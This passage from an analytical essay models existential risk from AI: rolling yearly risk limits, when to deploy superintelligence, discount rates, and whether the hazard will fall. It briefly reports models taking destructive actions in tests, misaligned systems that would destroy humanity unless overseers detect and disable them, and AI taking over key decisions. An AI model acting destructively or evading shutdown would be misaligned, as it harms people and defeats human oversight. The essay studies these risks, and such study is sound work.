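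This is a serious worry for AI, because a company can improve its models faster without speeding up the laws and institutions that govern them. It is less clear whether safety research would keep pace, since more capable AI can help with that too. In the model with a planner, policy adjusts immediately and optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth. They also say that their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

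They treat step risk, which they call transition risk, separately. Here the danger comes from developing new technology, so the hazard depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without a planner, the effect of going faster depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time spent at each technology level, so the total hazard is unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total doubles. ζ could be above 1 if several risky projects were harder to manage at once than one after another.

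If a planner has already begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the simulation's values. That high threshold depends on safety measures being able to cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against every biology laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

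Stopping technological development makes catastrophe certain if risk comes from the existing level of technology, but it is the safest choice if risk comes only from new developments. In Charles Jones's model of AI, where each proportional advance carries the same risk, the planner stops at a finite level of technology if γ is above 1. People who disagree about pausing AI may therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous it is to stay at the current level of technology.

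### When to take the step

Waiting to build superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which an aligned superintelligence might help to prevent. A simple model weighs this state risk against the step risk of AI. Humanity faces a background hazard of h a year until someone deploys a superintelligence. If that happens at time t, the system is aligned with probability p(t), which rises as safety research advances. An aligned system ends all further risk, and a misaligned one ends humanity. The chance of success is

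P(t) = p(t) × exp(−ht)

Waiting another year raises p but reduces the chance of survival by a proportion h. Waiting is worthwhile as long as p's proportional growth per year exceeds h, and the best time to deploy is when that growth rate falls to h.

Suppose the risk of misalignment falls at a rate of 10% a year, and let h be the annual background hazard. The best time to deploy is when the risk of misalignment reaches h/(h + 0.1), which is about 1% if h is 0.1%. If the risk is 20% today, humanity should wait about 30 years, which gives it an overall chance of success of about 96%. Deploying today would give it an 80% chance.

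A rolling limit of 0.1% a year on AI risk would forbid the 1% step. Developers would have to wait another 23 years for the risk to fall to 0.1%, and the chance of success would drop to 94.7%, because the limit doesn't count the background danger. The loss is small, though, and depends on developers knowing the risk accurately. If they had underestimated the risk of misalignment threefold throughout, the longer wait would raise the chance of success from 94.2% to 94.6%.

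In the model, if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, waiting forever makes catastrophe certain, so it is always best to deploy superintelligence eventually, even if it remains very dangerous. The argument against living with a constant risk therefore also supports taking a large gamble to escape it. This follows only if superintelligence is the only way to bring the background hazard down towards zero. If arms control or better vaccines could also do this, humanity could survive without ever deploying superintelligence.

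Individual actors may also want to deploy too early. A government that fears destruction by a rival might estimate its own background hazard at 1% a year, and by the same rule it would accept a 9% risk of misalignment. If a new safety technique cut the risk of misalignment from 12% to 8%, the government would deploy at once, at about eight times the risk that is best for humanity. The technique would make the world more dangerous if more patient developers would otherwise have deployed first.

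The answer depends heavily on the size of the background hazard. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged it low compared with the step risk from AI, which favours waiting. *Superintelligence 27* reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of alien civilizations, so something must keep nearly all of those stars from producing a civilization that spreads through space. A hostile AI is unlikely to be that obstacle, because one that spread through space would be as visible as the civilization it replaced. If the obstacle lies in our future, it is probably some other danger, and we should worry more about the risks we face before AI. But the obstacle may lie in our past, for example in the origin of life, and an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The lack of visible alien civilizations is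 therefore weak evidence about the hazard of waiting.

More recently, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He takes the point of view of people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within a century without a major medical advance. Their background hazard is much higher than humanity's, and he finds that they should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. In many cases, he recommends moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). According to a note at the start of the paper's online version, he left out how to minimize existential risk, so his result does not bear directly on how long humanity as a whole should wait.

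### Is there a time of perils?

All of these arguments assume or try to show that risk will be much lower later. Thorstad (2022) doubts this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, but future technology will be more powerful still, so their reasoning, taken at face value, suggests that the risk will rise. To expect a fall, they need to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage dangers that it cannot manage now.

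The risk would also have to fall soon. At a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, but the chance of surviving twenty is only about 1%. Even under a rolling limit of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving twenty centuries would be only 13.5% if the limit were fully used. Officials who adopt such a limit as a stopgap are therefore betting that the danger won't last that long.

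Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom should increase so much or how it would cut the risk so sharply. He takes unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would care about twenty times as many people. That might make it take existential risk up to twenty times more seriously, which he thinks is far less than the hypothesis needs. This argument seems too quick, because a united world could also stop races between countries, and that benefit does not depend on how many people each government cares about.

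Others expect settling space to make humanity safe, but it would help more against asteroids than against a hostile AI. Thorstad points out that natural disasters are a tiny part of the danger, since Ord puts their risk for the next century at 1 in 10,000. Settlements many light years apart might get years of warning about a hostile AI, but people could not build them for many millennia.

Thorstad considers the economic argument probably the best of those he examines. He was responding to an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption caused the risk, and he objected that the dangers people fear most, such as rogue AI and bioterrorism, come from technology instead. He also doubted that money could always buy safety. A system for deflecting asteroids, for instance, might do more harm than good, because people could use it to send an asteroid towards Earth. Finally, he argued real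 governments would spend too little on safety, since every country benefits from it and would rather leave the cost to others.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporters of the hypothesis have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and they believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It answers his first objection, because technology itself now raises the hazard. His doubt about buying safety now applies to the model's assumption that β is larger than α. His point about governments still stands, since the planner in the model always chooses the best policy. The model shows how the danger could pass if the world is governed well, but it doesn't show that ours will be.

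Thorstad also leaves out the argument that matters most for AI, which is that AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He mentions this possibility in a footnote but says the issue is too large for his paper. That is a fair limit on one paper, but many people who expect AI to be a single step expect it because of this argument.

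### What lasting oversight would require

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI over a few thousand years, and describes four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientists never find out how to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into such AI. In alignment, powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy us. In oversight, some powerful systems would destroy us if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them.

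Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance, so the result depends strongly on the guesses used. They reject the most optimistic figures and consider a total risk of at least 5% reasonable.

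Oversight is the story closest to a permanent risk limit, and Cappelen and colleagues think it faces especially hard problems. Every safety method passes through some fallible bottleneck, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Small risks also build up over time unless they are perfectly correlated. To have a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years at a constant hazard, humanity would need to keep the hazard at about 1 in 28,000 a year. Meanwhile, old safety methods might stop working as the systems grow more powerful.

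The most natural reply is that AI could help improve safety methods. But Cappelen and colleagues expect progress in safety to be sometimes ahead of progress in capabilities and sometimes behind. Even if safety is ahead most of the time, AI could destroy humanity during the periods when safety is behind. For example, if AI were perfectly safe except for one year in every fifty, when the risk was 1%, the chance of surviving 3,000 years would be about 55%.

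Repeated dangerous periods do not make catastrophe inevitable if they become safer fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to expect such periods, but they do not show that the risk in each must stay above some fixed level. They establish that survival through oversight would be very demanding, but not that it would be impossible.

The other three stories could end the danger without endless vigilance, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they would be stable. Suppose developers built a superintelligence that had no interest in humans and immediately left Earth. Companies would then try again to build a system they could use. A ban would have to hold for thousands of years despite the temptation to break it. Accidents have turned people against technologies before, as the Hindenburg disaster did with airships, but none of the cases Cappelen and colleagues consider has shaped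 a technology for anything like a thousand years.

Their last worry about oversight is that making AI safer may lead to new risks. As long as AI systems seem safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, and they may give up a little control for a large gain in power. A constant rolling limit would not discourage this. If a better safety method halved the risk from today's systems, developers could build more dangerous ones until the total risk returned to where it was, without exceeding the limit. The limit would then help prolong the danger, when it was meant to contain the risk until the danger passed.

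## The case for accepting a finite expected future

People who want a lifetime cap and people who expect the danger to pass both want humanity to have some chance of lasting forever. A third group gives up that aim. They can accept a rolling limit even though it implies eventual catastrophe, depending on how soon the catastrophe is likely to come and how much good people get from AI before then.

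Under one possible policy, AI carries a one in a billion risk of terminal catastrophe every year, forever. Under another, developers take a single 50% risk this year and no risk afterward. The first policy makes catastrophe certain eventually, while the second leaves a 50% chance of surviving forever. But humanity's chance of lasting another million years is 99.9% under the first policy and 50% under the second. Most people would choose the first, so they cannot think that the certainty of eventual catastrophe is enough reason to reject a policy. The case for accepting a constant yearly risk depends on how large the risk is, how large the benefits are, and how much weight we give to people who live later.

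### The risk humanity already runs

Acceptance is easier to defend if humanity was never going to last forever. More than 99% of the species that have ever existed are extinct, and an asteroid, a volcanic eruption or a new disease could end ours too. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high this natural risk could be from how long humans have already survived, because a list of known dangers might leave something out.

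Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, so by the same one-in-ten standard, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

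This method may be biased because only a species that has survived can use it. If science takes a very long time to develop, anyone who does the calculation will find a long record of survival, however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. When they treated the arrival of scientific observers as a single chance event, the correction raised their bounds by less than a factor of two. Under a very high extinction rate, the few species that produced scientists would have done so early and would see only a short record behind them. The bias is severe only if observers need a nearly fixed time to appear, close to the full 200,000 years, which the researchers find implausible.

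Their bounds cover only dangers that our ancestors also faced, so they don't apply to nuclear weapons, biological weapons or AI, the newest of the three.

Suppose the natural risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, so that humanity could expect to last 870,000 years without AI. An AI hazard of one in ten million a year would shorten that to about 800,000 years, and a hazard of 0.1% a year would shorten it to about 999 years. Natural risk is therefore a good reply to anyone who demands that AI carry no risk, but a poor defence of a limit of 0.1% a year, which is 870 times higher. People may also learn to reduce the natural risk, for example by finding dangerous asteroids early.

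### What a finite future is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad values such a future with what he calls the Simple Model, which he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens afterward. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 1% a century, the future is worth 99 centuries like this one. At 20% it is worth four, and at 0.1% a century, 999. A rolling limit of 0.1% a year, if fully used, amounts to a risk of about 9.5% a century, which makes the future worth about 9.5 centuries.

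Someone who accepts a finite future can fairly say that 99 centuries is a long time, nearly twice as long as people have had writing. But the level of a permanent limit still matters a great deal, because it applies in every century. In the Simple Model, halving the risk in every century, from 1% to 0.5%, adds 100 centuries of value, while halving it in this century alone adds half a century, whatever the initial risk.

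The assumption that all centuries are equally valuable also favours accepting a finite expected future. Later centuries may hold more people, or people with better lives. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the total expected value becomes v(1 − r)/r². Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% a century then makes the future about 100 times as valuable, compared with about ten times when all centuries are equal. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut makes the future about 1,000 times as valuable. Thorstad is wary of assuming that value will grow rapidly for long, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

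### How much the discount rate decides

Economists usually give less weight to a benefit the later it arrives. Let ρ be the yearly rate at which that weight falls, h the yearly hazard, and v the value of a year, which stays constant. A year at time t then has weight exp(−ρt), and humanity survives to enjoy it with probability exp(−ht). Adding up all future years gives

V = v/(ρ + h)

With no hazard, the future would be worth v/ρ, so the hazard destroys a share h/(ρ + h) of its value.

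| Discount rate | Loss at a hazard of 1% a year | Loss at 0.1% a year | Loss at 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A hazard of 0.1% a year therefore looks small to someone who discounts the future at 3% a year. If AI made every year of life 3.3% better, the gain would outweigh the risk. At a discount rate of 0.1%, AI would have to make life twice as good to outweigh the same risk. With no discounting and a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, it would have to make life 871 times as good.

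Much of the case for acceptance therefore depends on whether a discount rate like 3% is defensible. Part of the usual reason for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. This is a good reason to discount money, but not to discount future people's lives or happiness, which a terminal catastrophe would take away.

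Another reason is that a distant benefit may never arrive. The formula already allows for this through h, so raising ρ to reflect the danger from AI would count it twice. Thorstad points out that people who think existential risk is high can give little weight to the far future because of this uncertainty alone. A risk of 20% a century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.2% a year. But it would be circular for a regulator, who chooses the hazard, to set a high limit, conclude that humanity will probably not last long, and then cite that short future as the reason a high limit does little harm.

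That leaves pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Thorstad notes that many philosophers find this hard to justify. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it implies that one death today matters as much as 20 deaths a century from now, or about 3 million deaths 500 years from now.

One defence is that people are impatient, and a democratic government should respect what its citizens want. But a woman who would rather have a holiday this year than next is choosing for herself, and her impatience does not show that a stranger's life is worth less because the stranger was born later. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* lists myopia and bounded rationality among the things a discount rate may reflect. These may explain how people behave, but a regulator should try to correct for them rather than build them into a permanent rule.

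A better defence appeals to partiality. Most of us care more about our children than about our remote descendants, and many people think this is right. But partiality does not lead to a constant yearly discount rate. Someone born in 1,000 years is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 500, yet discounting at 3% a year would have us care about them 3 million times less.

People also discount because they fear that the alternative asks too much. If all future lives count equally, the present generation might have to give up nearly everything to lower risks slightly. This worry is serious, but we can address it by limiting how much any generation must sacrifice, without claiming that later lives matter less. A pure discount rate of 0.1% a year is easier to accept, since one death today would then matter as much as 1.6 deaths 500 years from now. But at that rate, a hazard of 0.1%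 a year still halves the expected value of the future.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

In the 2023 working paper that became *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. When the planner switches it off, the risk ends and people keep the higher consumption. In this model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so the discount rate does not affect the choice.

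How long the planner should run the AI depends on how much a year of life is worth. Jones values it at about $250,000 in the United States, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, and the planner should stop the AI when it reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the planner should stop when the ratio reaches 10. With a 2% risk, the threshold is 5, which is already below six, so the planner should never start.

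The ratio rises at a speed that depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. The table gives the best running time and the cumulative risk. The 1% and 2% columns are Jones's, and the last column applies his formula to a rolling limit of 0.1%.

| γ | Risk of 1% a year | Risk of 2% a year | Risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years, 33% in total | Never run it | 940 years, 61% in total |
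| 2 | 4.5 years, 4% in total | Never run it | 27 years, 2.6% in total |
| 3 | 2.4 years, 2% in total | Never run it | 14 years, 1.4% in total |

When γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before the planner stops, but when γ is 2 it must grow by only 57%. The figure of 940 years mainly shows that γ = 1 is a strange assumption over such long periods. It should not be taken literally, because consumption would by then be about 10⁴¹ times what it is today.

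In every case, the planner eventually switches the AI off. Even someone willing to take a one in three chance of extinction would not accept the risk forever, because the gains from further growth become too small to justify it. The model therefore supports a limited period of risk but gives little support to a permanent rolling limit. This conclusion would change if people could not keep the benefits after switching the AI off, for example because it ran their hospitals and power stations. They would then have to choose between a lasting hazard and a much poorer life.

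Jones also considers a one-time risk taken when people adopt the AI. If the AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. Making the AI even more productive barely raises this limit when γ is above 1. Even if the AI immediately gave people infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk with γ = 2 would be only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much people can benefit from consumption.

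Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, and Jones describes them as being in the same units as extinction risk.

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the future is more cautious if AI brings only consumption, and the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also lengthens lives, it lengthens them for everyone who comes later. In one of his examples, the same number of people are born each year and there is no discounting. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. The example assumes that humanity must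 take the risk now or never have the longer lives. If a safer AI could provide them a century later, the loss from waiting would be small compared with the loss from extinction.

### When the hazard lasts

A lasting hazard is closer to a permanent rolling limit. Growiec and Prettner compare a world in which AI takes over the main decisions and consumption grows by 30% a year with one in which people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. They ask how much danger a planner would accept to get the faster growth. The table shows their answers at a discount rate of 3%. In the last column, the hazard rises with consumption towards a ceiling, and the figure shown is the highest ceiling the planner would accept.

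| γ | Highest single risk at takeover | Earliest date for certain extinction | Highest lasting hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years | 8.9% a year |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 1.7% a year |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 0.009% a year |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 0.00004% a year |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, which would make a rolling limit of 0.1% a year about 11 times too high. The third column supports the basic idea behind acceptance, since the planner would accept even certain extinction if it came late enough. But that is only because a 3% discount rate gives people living 200 years from now about 1/400 of the weight of people alive today.

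These low tolerances also depend on a questionable assumption about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life at zero when consumption falls to a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption with γ at 1.5, compared with six times in Jones's model. People who value their lives that highly have almost nothing to gain from growth, so they refuse almost any risk.

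If we repeat the calculation with Jones's value of life and γ = 2, a planner with a discount rate of 3% would accept a constant hazard of up to about 0.25% a year in return for the faster growth. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the highest acceptable hazard falls to about 1 in 137,000 a year. A rolling limit of 0.1% a year is well below the first threshold but more than 100 times the second, so the discount rate matters at least as much here as anything we might learn about AI.

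### The interests of people alive today

The case that Bostrom makes for developing superintelligence counts only people alive today and does not depend on discounting. Their average remaining life expectancy is about 40 years. If an aligned superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the risk of death would be about 0.07% a year, and people could expect to live for around 1,400 more years. Suppose launching it carried a risk x of killing everyone at once. Launching would raise life expectancy as long as

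(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

The result depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. Many people would also refuse a gamble that raised their average lifespan. As Bostrom notes, few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

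In his model, all the danger comes at the launch, whereas under a rolling limit it would continue. A death rate of 0.07% a year gives a life expectancy of about 1,430 years. If AI also carried a lasting hazard of 0.1% a year, the total would be 0.17%, and life expectancy would fall to about 590 years. Each person would then have about a 59% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

By this standard, people alive today would still gain a great deal. Their life expectancy would exceed the present 40 years even if the hazard stayed at 2.4% a year, a level at which humanity could expect to last only about 41 years. Yet the longer people live, the more they should want to reduce the hazard. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% a year would raise their life expectancy from about 590 years to 1,250. Someone who accepts a high limit because AI will bring very long lives would bear most of the long-run risk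 themselves.

Waiting also looks much worse if we count only existing people. Suppose again that the risk of misalignment is 20% today and falls at a rate of 10% a year. When the only harm from delay was a background risk to humanity of 0.1% a year, the best wait was about 30 years. With Bostrom's figures, it is about three and a half months, because 2.5% of existing people die each year.

Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young people with comfortable lives, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay further. This is a strong point against treating caution as harmless, but it assumes that the old and the poor would receive the new medicine.

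Including future generations changes the answer. If 8 billion people were alive at any time for the next 870,000 years, they would live about 7,000 trillion years in total. Giving everyone alive today another 1,360 years would add about 11 trillion, or 0.16% of that total. If people could get the same medicine later from a safer system, taking a single risk above about 0.16% would lose more years of life than it gained.

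### Who bears the risk and who agrees to it

With 8 billion people alive, a hazard of 0.1% a year means 8 million expected deaths a year. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI medicine prevented more than about 13% of those deaths, AI would save more people than it killed, on average. This is probably the best argument for accepting the risk, because it does not require us to give less weight to anyone now alive.

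But with 8 million expected deaths a year, nobody would die in a catastrophe in most years, and everyone would die in one year. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, and that many people think the first is worse. They have good reason to think so, because if a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could mourn them, raise children and rebuild, while extinction would also end everything that people hope will outlast them.

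Ordinary safety policy puts a high price on this much risk even if we ignore the future. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. On that basis, the average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Avoiding a hazard of 0.1% a year would be worth $10,000 per person annually, which is more than a tenth of the country's income. A regulator who set the limit at 0.1% would need to show that AI's benefits to people exceed this amount, or that reducing the risk further would cost more.

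Consent is harder to arrange for this risk than for most dangers. A passenger can refuse to fly, but even people who never use AI cannot opt out of a terminal catastrophe. Companies often pay for the harm they do, and courts can force them to. A terminal catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate, so any payment would have to come in advance.

A few people might also make the choice for everyone else. Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders and the heads of AI companies to decide, and their careers suggest they are unusually willing to gamble. In an article about Jones's model, Stanford's business school also asks whose interests will guide AI when people differ in how much risk they can tolerate. At a yearly risk of 1%, someone with γ = 1 would accept a total risk of 33%, while someone with γ = 3 would accept only 2%. Voting on the level of risk could be fairer than leaving it to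 a boardroom, but the people who lost the vote would still face the risk.

A constant limit is fairer to later generations than a lifetime cap in one respect, because each generation faces the same yearly hazard and has the same freedom to use AI. But later generations face the hazard only if they exist. Some philosophers think we do no wrong to people who are never born, because there is nobody to wrong. Even on that view, accepting the risk harms the people alive when the catastrophe comes. If it comes in 2700, everyone alive then will die or lose their future, without having had a say in the decision that started the risk. The loss is far greater if we also count the people who would have lived afterward. A hazard of 0.1% a year would reduce an expected future of 870,000 years by more than 99.8%.

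### A small chance of a very safe future

The calculations so far have treated the long-run hazard as known. If we are unsure whether it will stay high, a modest chance that it falls very low can account for most of the expected value.

Suppose we are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 1% a century forever, and think there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 1 in 100,000 a century after this century. Under the Simple Model, the future is worth 99 centuries in the first case and about 99,000 in the second. The weighted average is about 1,088 centuries, and 91% of it comes from the very unlikely second case. Removing this century's risk would now be worth about 11 centuries, compared with one if we were sure that the risk would never fall.

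This reply depends on how soon the safe period would begin. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers a 20% risk per century during a time of perils, followed by 0.1% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if they last fifty. If the risk before the safe period is lower, that period can begin later and still add substantial expected value. For example, if developers take all the risk allowed by a rolling limit of 0.1% a year until the safe period arrives, and we again give it a 1% chance of arriving, the expected future without it is about 9.5 centuries. A safe period beginning after 20 centuries would add about 135 centuries to that, while one beginning after 50 would add only about seven.

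Some people distrust any argument that lets a small chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else, because by the same reasoning a one in a trillion chance of a sufficiently long future could decide every policy question. This objection is strong against very small probabilities, but 1% is not so small. People routinely insure their homes against fires less likely than that. A more damaging objection is that present efforts may do little to bring about the safe period, since later generations would control most of the risk.

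Discounting also weakens the reply. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless future without risk is worth only about 33 years like this one, so it hardly matters whether humanity reaches a safe period in 500 years. Anyone who rejects such a high rate for human lives must take the possibility of a safe period seriously.

It also changes what a regulator should accept. If developers always used the full allowance, accepting a limit of 0.1% a year for ten years would reduce humanity's chance of reaching a safe future by about 1%, while accepting it permanently would reduce that chance to zero.

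## Evidence on whether AI risk is falling

Humanity can survive forever under a rolling limit only if the real hazard drops below the limit and keeps falling fast enough. It is hard to tell whether this is happening, because no terminal catastrophe has occurred and evidence from one would come too late to use. Researchers therefore have to rely on the causes of the hazard, the years humanity has already survived, and tests of current AI systems.

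### Three factors in the hazard

Suppose N people or AI systems could each cause a terminal catastrophe. Each has a chance a of doing something dangerous in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and each dangerous act has a chance s of ending in catastrophe. If they act independently and the chances are small, the yearly hazard is about

h = N × a × s

Better safety training lowers a, and cheaper AI raises N. More capable AI usually raises s, although better defences lower it. Suppose a falls by 20% a year while N grows by 15% and s by 10%. After ten years, each actor is about a ninth as likely to do something dangerous as at the start, but the hazard is 13% higher.

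Something like this may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, whose benchmark results Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as a striking leap. According to *Overview*, an independent summary of the card, the rate of destructive actions in tests fell about thirtyfold, from 25% two generations earlier to 0.8%. Anthropic still judged that the model posed the greatest alignment risk of any of its models so far, because its rare misaligned actions could do more damage. Even after a thirtyfold drop, the total danger would rise if people gave such a model ten times as much work and each destructive act were four times as likely to end in disaster.

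In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2018) modeled how growth in the number of actors able to end civilization would shorten its survival. If each of E actors has a yearly probability P of ending civilization, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos put E at about two currently, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, but thought that biotechnology could raise it enormously. Nearly 180,000 people had written five or more papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If 10,000 people could end civilization, and each had a one in 10 million chance of doing so in any year, the cumulative risk would reach 1% in about ten years. Sotos noted that machine intelligences with the same ability would also count as actors.

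If E grows at a rate r, the danger that would have built up over a long period builds up sooner. Sotos finds the new median by setting the two totals equal:

new median = ln(1 + r × old median) / r

If the median survival time is 600 years with a constant number of actors, 1% annual growth in that number cuts the median to about 190 years, and 5% growth cuts it to about 69. Sotos warns that exponential growth becomes absurd over very long periods, so the formula is useful only for the first few centuries.

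A 1% yearly fall in P would cancel 1% growth in E. The median would return to 600 years, but catastrophe would still be certain eventually. If P fell by 2% a year, the hazard would fall by about 1% a year, and humanity would have about an 89% chance of surviving forever. Safety per actor therefore has to keep improving faster than the number of capable actors grows.

Counting the actors is difficult for AI. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a million copies don't count as a million independent actors. For loss of control, the number of different models may matter more than the number of copies, while for misuse, the number of people with access matters most. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends Sotos's formula to actors with different probabilities. When the probabilities are small, the hazards from each group add up, so a few reckless actors can outweigh many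 careful ones. Ten thousand people who each have a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year would add 0.001% to the annual risk, but ten people with a one in 10,000 chance each would add 0.1%.

Access to capable AI is spreading. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on hacking tasks. Two recent ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. So when a company restricts its best model to trusted customers, others can get something similar sooner than they used to.

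### What safe years can show

By the usual 95% standard, n safe years rule out any annual risk that would have given humanity less than a 5% chance of surviving that long. Ten safe years therefore rule out only annual risks above about 26%. Over longer periods the threshold is about 3/n, so a safe century would rule out annual risks above about 3%. Confirming that developers had met an annual limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe years. For a limit of one in a million, it would take about three million, which is longer than the genus *Homo* has existed.

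Engineers can set a limit on the risk of a nuclear reactor accident sooner by pooling records from many reactors. If 400 reactors ran for ten years without core damage, their 4,000 reactor-years of experience would rule out a risk above about 0.075% per reactor-year. Pooling helps much less with a terminal AI catastrophe. A thousand AI systems running safely for ten years would rule out a risk above about 0.03% per system each year. But if each system carried that much risk, the thousand together would carry a risk of about 26% a year, the same figure that ten safe years gave without pooling.

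These figures also hold only if the hazard was the same in every year of the record. Ten safe years with weak systems provide little evidence about the hazard from stronger ones, and developers replace their leading models within months.

### When nobody knows the true hazard

An observer who starts with some belief about the hazard can still learn from safe years. If the observer initially considers a hazard of zero and a hazard of 1% a year equally likely, a safe century lowers the probability of the 1% hazard from 50% to 26.8%. The estimated hazard therefore falls from 0.5% to about 0.27% a year, and the estimated chance of surviving forever rises from 50% to about 73%.

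A second observer is sure that there is some constant hazard but does not know how large it is. Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with two settings, k and b. The estimated hazard is k/b. Each safe year adds one to b and leaves k alone, so after t safe years the estimate is k/(b + t). The chance of surviving t years, as judged at the start, is

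S(t) = (b / (b + t))ᵏ

This goes to zero as t grows, whatever the values of k and b. The table compares the two observers, with k = 0.5 and b = 100 for the second.

| Safe years | Estimated hazard, even odds | Estimated hazard, gamma | Chance of lasting this long, even odds | Chance of lasting this long, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.27% | 0.25% | 68% | 71% |
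| 1,000 | 0.00004% | 0.045% | 50% | 30% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 0.005% | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost zero | 0.00005% | 50% | 1% |

The observers agree about the hazard at the start and nearly agree after a century, yet one puts the chance of surviving forever at 50% and the other puts it at zero. They differ because the more optimistic observer gave some probability to a hazard of exactly zero. If that observer had instead given even odds to hazards of 1% a year and one in a million a year, the estimates for the first century would hardly change, but catastrophe would eventually be certain. A regulator could not use a hundred years of safety to tell which of these beliefs was right.

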